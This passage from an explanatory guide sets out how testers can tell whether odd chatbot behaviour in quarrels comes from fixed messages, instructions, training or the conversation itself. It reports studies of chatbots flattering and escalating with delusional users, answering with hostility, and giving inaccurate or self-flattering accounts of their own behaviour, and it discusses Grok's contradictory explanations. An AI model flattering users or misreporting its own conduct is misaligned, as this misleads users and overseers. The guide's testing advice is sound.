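- the model itself, because a vendor may use different versions under similar names
- tools such as web search
- filters and other processing of the finished answer

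The team controlled for many of these. They disabled memory, opened a new browser profile for each trial and sent the questions to the apps and the API within seconds of each other. Accuracy was still 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. For the five systems with approximate copies of the apps' system prompts, adding those copies reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points, though the copies may have been out of date. Settings for randomness and reasoning did not explain the gap either.

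The differences were largest in a test of sycophancy, which is closer to our subject than school mathematics. The researchers showed the models accounts of personal conflicts, along with versions that reversed the moral roles, and measured how often each model avoided siding with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 72.6% of cases through the API but only 44.2% in the app. GPT 5.3 Instant scored slightly better in the app, but the difference was not statistically significant.

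Hostility may also differ between the API and the app. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models through both, and the models' answers were less hostile through the API. Answering a questionnaire is different from arguing with a user, but the result suggests that a model that stays polite through the API may be ruder in the app.

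A chatbot may behave better or worse through the API than in its app, so no simple correction would account for the difference. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. With GPT-4o, they found nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as flattery and escalation, through the API as in the ChatGPT app, but with GPT-5 they found more in the app.

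So both halves of a comparison should use the same route. If Claude insists on kindness on the API only when the line is included, the line has an effect there and probably has some effect in the app too, though the exact rates may differ.

### Shorten the history and change the model

If removing instructions doesn't stop the behaviour, the tester should edit the conversation. They could delete the insults while keeping the task, or delete the chatbot's earlier mistake. In Bing's argument about the *Avatar* film, for example, the cause might be Bing's first wrong answer rather than anything the user wrote.

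Deleting the quarrel also shortens the conversation, which could itself change the behaviour. The tester should therefore also try keeping the quarrel and deleting an equally long, harmless stretch. If the behaviour stops only when the quarrel is deleted, the quarrel contributed to it. If it stops in both versions, length is a better explanation. This test could have checked Microsoft's claim about long Bing chats.

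Even a clear result doesn't rule out training as the cause. A company may have rewarded the model for withdrawing when users insult it, and such a model would also stop withdrawing once the insults stopped.

It can help to give another version of the model the same prompt and conversation history. If only one version demands an apology, the difference probably lies in their training. If both do, they may share training data, or the conversation may be enough to prompt the demand in either version. However, the history contains replies that the second version didn't write, and Ensign and colleagues found that this can make models leave much more often. The tester should also repeat the conversation with the second version writing all the replies itself.

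A model can change without getting a new name. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 on the API with another team's August benchmark run, which used the same 14 opening prompts. In August, the model showed roughly ten times more bad behaviour than good, and by October the ratio had reversed. Small differences between the two teams' methods could explain the change, but this is less likely because GPT-4o's results stayed about the same.

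A tester who does all the runs with an instruction in August and all the runs without it in October could mistake the effect of an update between those months for an effect of the instruction. Alternating runs with and without the instruction on the same day avoids this.

### Why the chatbot's own explanation is weak evidence

Many users skip all of this and ask the chatbot to explain its behavior. The answer is usually fluent, but it is just a plausible explanation that the model generates from the transcript, including its own strange reply.

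Gizmodo (2025) counted at least three contradictory explanations from Grok after X briefly suspended the chatbot's account in August 2025. According to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025), Grok told some users that X had suspended it for accusing Israel and the United States of genocide, and told others that the cause was technical bugs or the platform's rules on hateful conduct. Elon Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said Grok didn't know the reason. Musk had an interest in playing down the matter, but he was probably right about Grok, because the model had no obvious access to information about X's decision.

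A chatbot may be an unreliable source on its own replies as well as on its account. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict their behaviour in nine sets of tests, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but it was about the same, 0.28, when they were asked about capable AI agents in general instead of themselves.

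The models' answers therefore seem to reflect a general idea of how AI assistants behave. They were also biased, as models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject, but it sometimes did. Because the study tested predictions rather than explanations of past behaviour, it is only indirect evidence about a chatbot's account of a past quarrel.

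*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to guess which text a teenager had written, then told them the answer and asked them to explain their mistakes. The models blamed the text or the test in only 4 of 603 sessions. One model mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, yet it was the most affected by the bias it described. A chatbot's confession, such as "I was being defensive", may therefore be no more accurate than a denial.

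*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons for this unreliability. A model produces an explanation by the same process as any other text, without access to a record of how it reached its decision. It may also give the explanation that the user seems to want, so it can answer yes to both "Were you offended?" and "Did a filter stop you?"

There is also evidence that a model's explanations of its own behaviour can be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour better after reading its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted a concept, such as "all caps", into a model's activations. Claude Opus 4.1 could sometimes detect the insertion and name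 the concept. But when it added that the thought felt "overly intense", the researchers suspected that this description was an embellishment.

A chatbot's explanation of its own behavior may be partly accurate, but the user can't tell which part, so it is best treated as a hypothesis to test. If a chatbot says it left because of the insults, the user can rerun the conversation without them and count how often it still leaves. The user can also ask for the reason in 20 separate copies of the conversation. If every copy gives a different reason, the answers are unreliable, but even if they all agree, they could still be wrong.

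### The "AI girlfriend" who ended a relationship

In January 2026, news sites reported that an "AI girlfriend" had broken up with an anonymous Reddit user because he objected to feminism. The Daily Dot quotes his complaint, "You are feminist, who does that", and the reply, which began "She takes a deep breath, trying to remain calm." The chatbot said that feminism mattered to it and that perhaps they weren't compatible. We Got This Covered's *‘Good for her’* reports that it also refused to pretend to be someone else "just to appease you". After he called this insane, it wrote that there was nothing more to discuss.

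mitú's *Not Even Chatbots Want To Date Conservative Men* reports that the user deleted his post and that somebody else reposted the images. The user didn't immediately answer the Daily Dot's questions. The articles all rely on the same screenshots, so they don't confirm one another.

The reply doesn't look like a fixed message, because it responds to what he wrote. The line about a deep breath reads like narration in a story, which suggests that the model was playing a character. Beyond that, the evidence fits several causes:

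- The app's developer may have described the character as a feminist who stands by her values.
- The user may have chosen those traits himself, or picked a ready-made character without reading the description.
- Training may have made the model defend equal rights whatever character it plays.
- The model may have continued a lovers' quarrel in the way such scenes often end.

The user believed that somebody had programmed his chatbot girlfriend to be a feminist, while a commenter thought the model had learned from real women's messages on dating sites. Neither had any evidence. It is also unclear from the coverage whether the app closed the chat. The character may have ended the relationship and then answered his next message.

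Checking the persona settings would settle much of this. If they described a feminist character, a tester could remove that description and repeat the quarrel to see whether the chatbot reacted the same way. The full log would also show whether the user had asked for an argument or a break-up scene. Without the app's name, the settings and the log, we can only list possible causes.

### Can an outsider ever call behaviour emergent?

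The main objection to this procedure is that a tester can call behaviour emergent, the last category, only after excluding every other cause. With a closed product, they can't see the training data or the whole prompt, so a sceptic could reasonably say that "emergent" just means the tester ran out of tests.

For most closed products, this is correct, and a firm verdict is out of reach. But a tester can look for positive signs that the conversation itself produced the behaviour:

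- The behaviour becomes more common as the quarrel grows and less common when the tester deletes the quarrel, while deleting harmless text has no effect.
- The reply uses details of the conversation in ways that nobody would have planned. No company would have trained Bing to tell a user that his phone had a virus because it showed the right year.
- The wording and the arguments vary between runs, but the conflict develops in a similar way.
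- An openly available model continues the same transcript in the same way before it has had any safety tuning. This shows that learning from human writing can be enough to produce the behaviour, although the closed model may still have a different cause.
- The behaviour conflicts with what the vendor says it wants. This is weak on its own, because training often has effects that the vendor didn't intend.

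Each sign also partly fits a trained habit. A model that learned to withdraw from insults would withdraw more often as the insults increased. But a trained habit is a poor explanation for a bizarre, detailed argument that depends on one particular mistake. When several signs point to an emergent cause, "probably emergent" is a fair conclusion. Otherwise, the tester can still report narrower, more certain findings, such as that the known instructions had no measurable effect and that removing the insults halved the rate.

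Many episodes have more than one cause, so the table includes mixed cases.

| Observation | Most likely cause | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Text disappears and a stock sentence replaces it | Fixed message | A connection fault, or a newly written replacement |
| The same sentence appears in unrelated chats, but nothing disappears | Fixed message or training | An instruction to use that wording |
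| The behaviour stops when the tester removes one line | Instruction | A model update between the two sets of runs |
| The behaviour continues without a system prompt and with almost no history | Training | A filter that also covers the API |
| One model version does it and another doesn't, with the same prompt and history | Training | A filter that covers only one version |
| The behaviour follows the quarrel, and the replies use its details in unexpected ways | Emergent | A trained response to hostility |
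| Endings fall from 70% to 10% without the suspect line | Mixed: mostly instruction, with a remainder from training or the conversation | Another line in the prompt |
| The prompt says only "stand your ground", and the model demands an apology during a quarrel | Mixed: instructed and emergent | Training that rewarded firmness |
| The model calls a tool, and the app displays a notice | Mixed: fixed notice, written rules, and a decision that training and the conversation influence | A classifier that closes the chat with the same notice |
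| The app does it, but the API with the published prompt doesn't | Undecided | A filter, memory, unpublished instructions or a different model |
| Only cropped screenshots survive | Undecided | Any of the four causes, or a fake |
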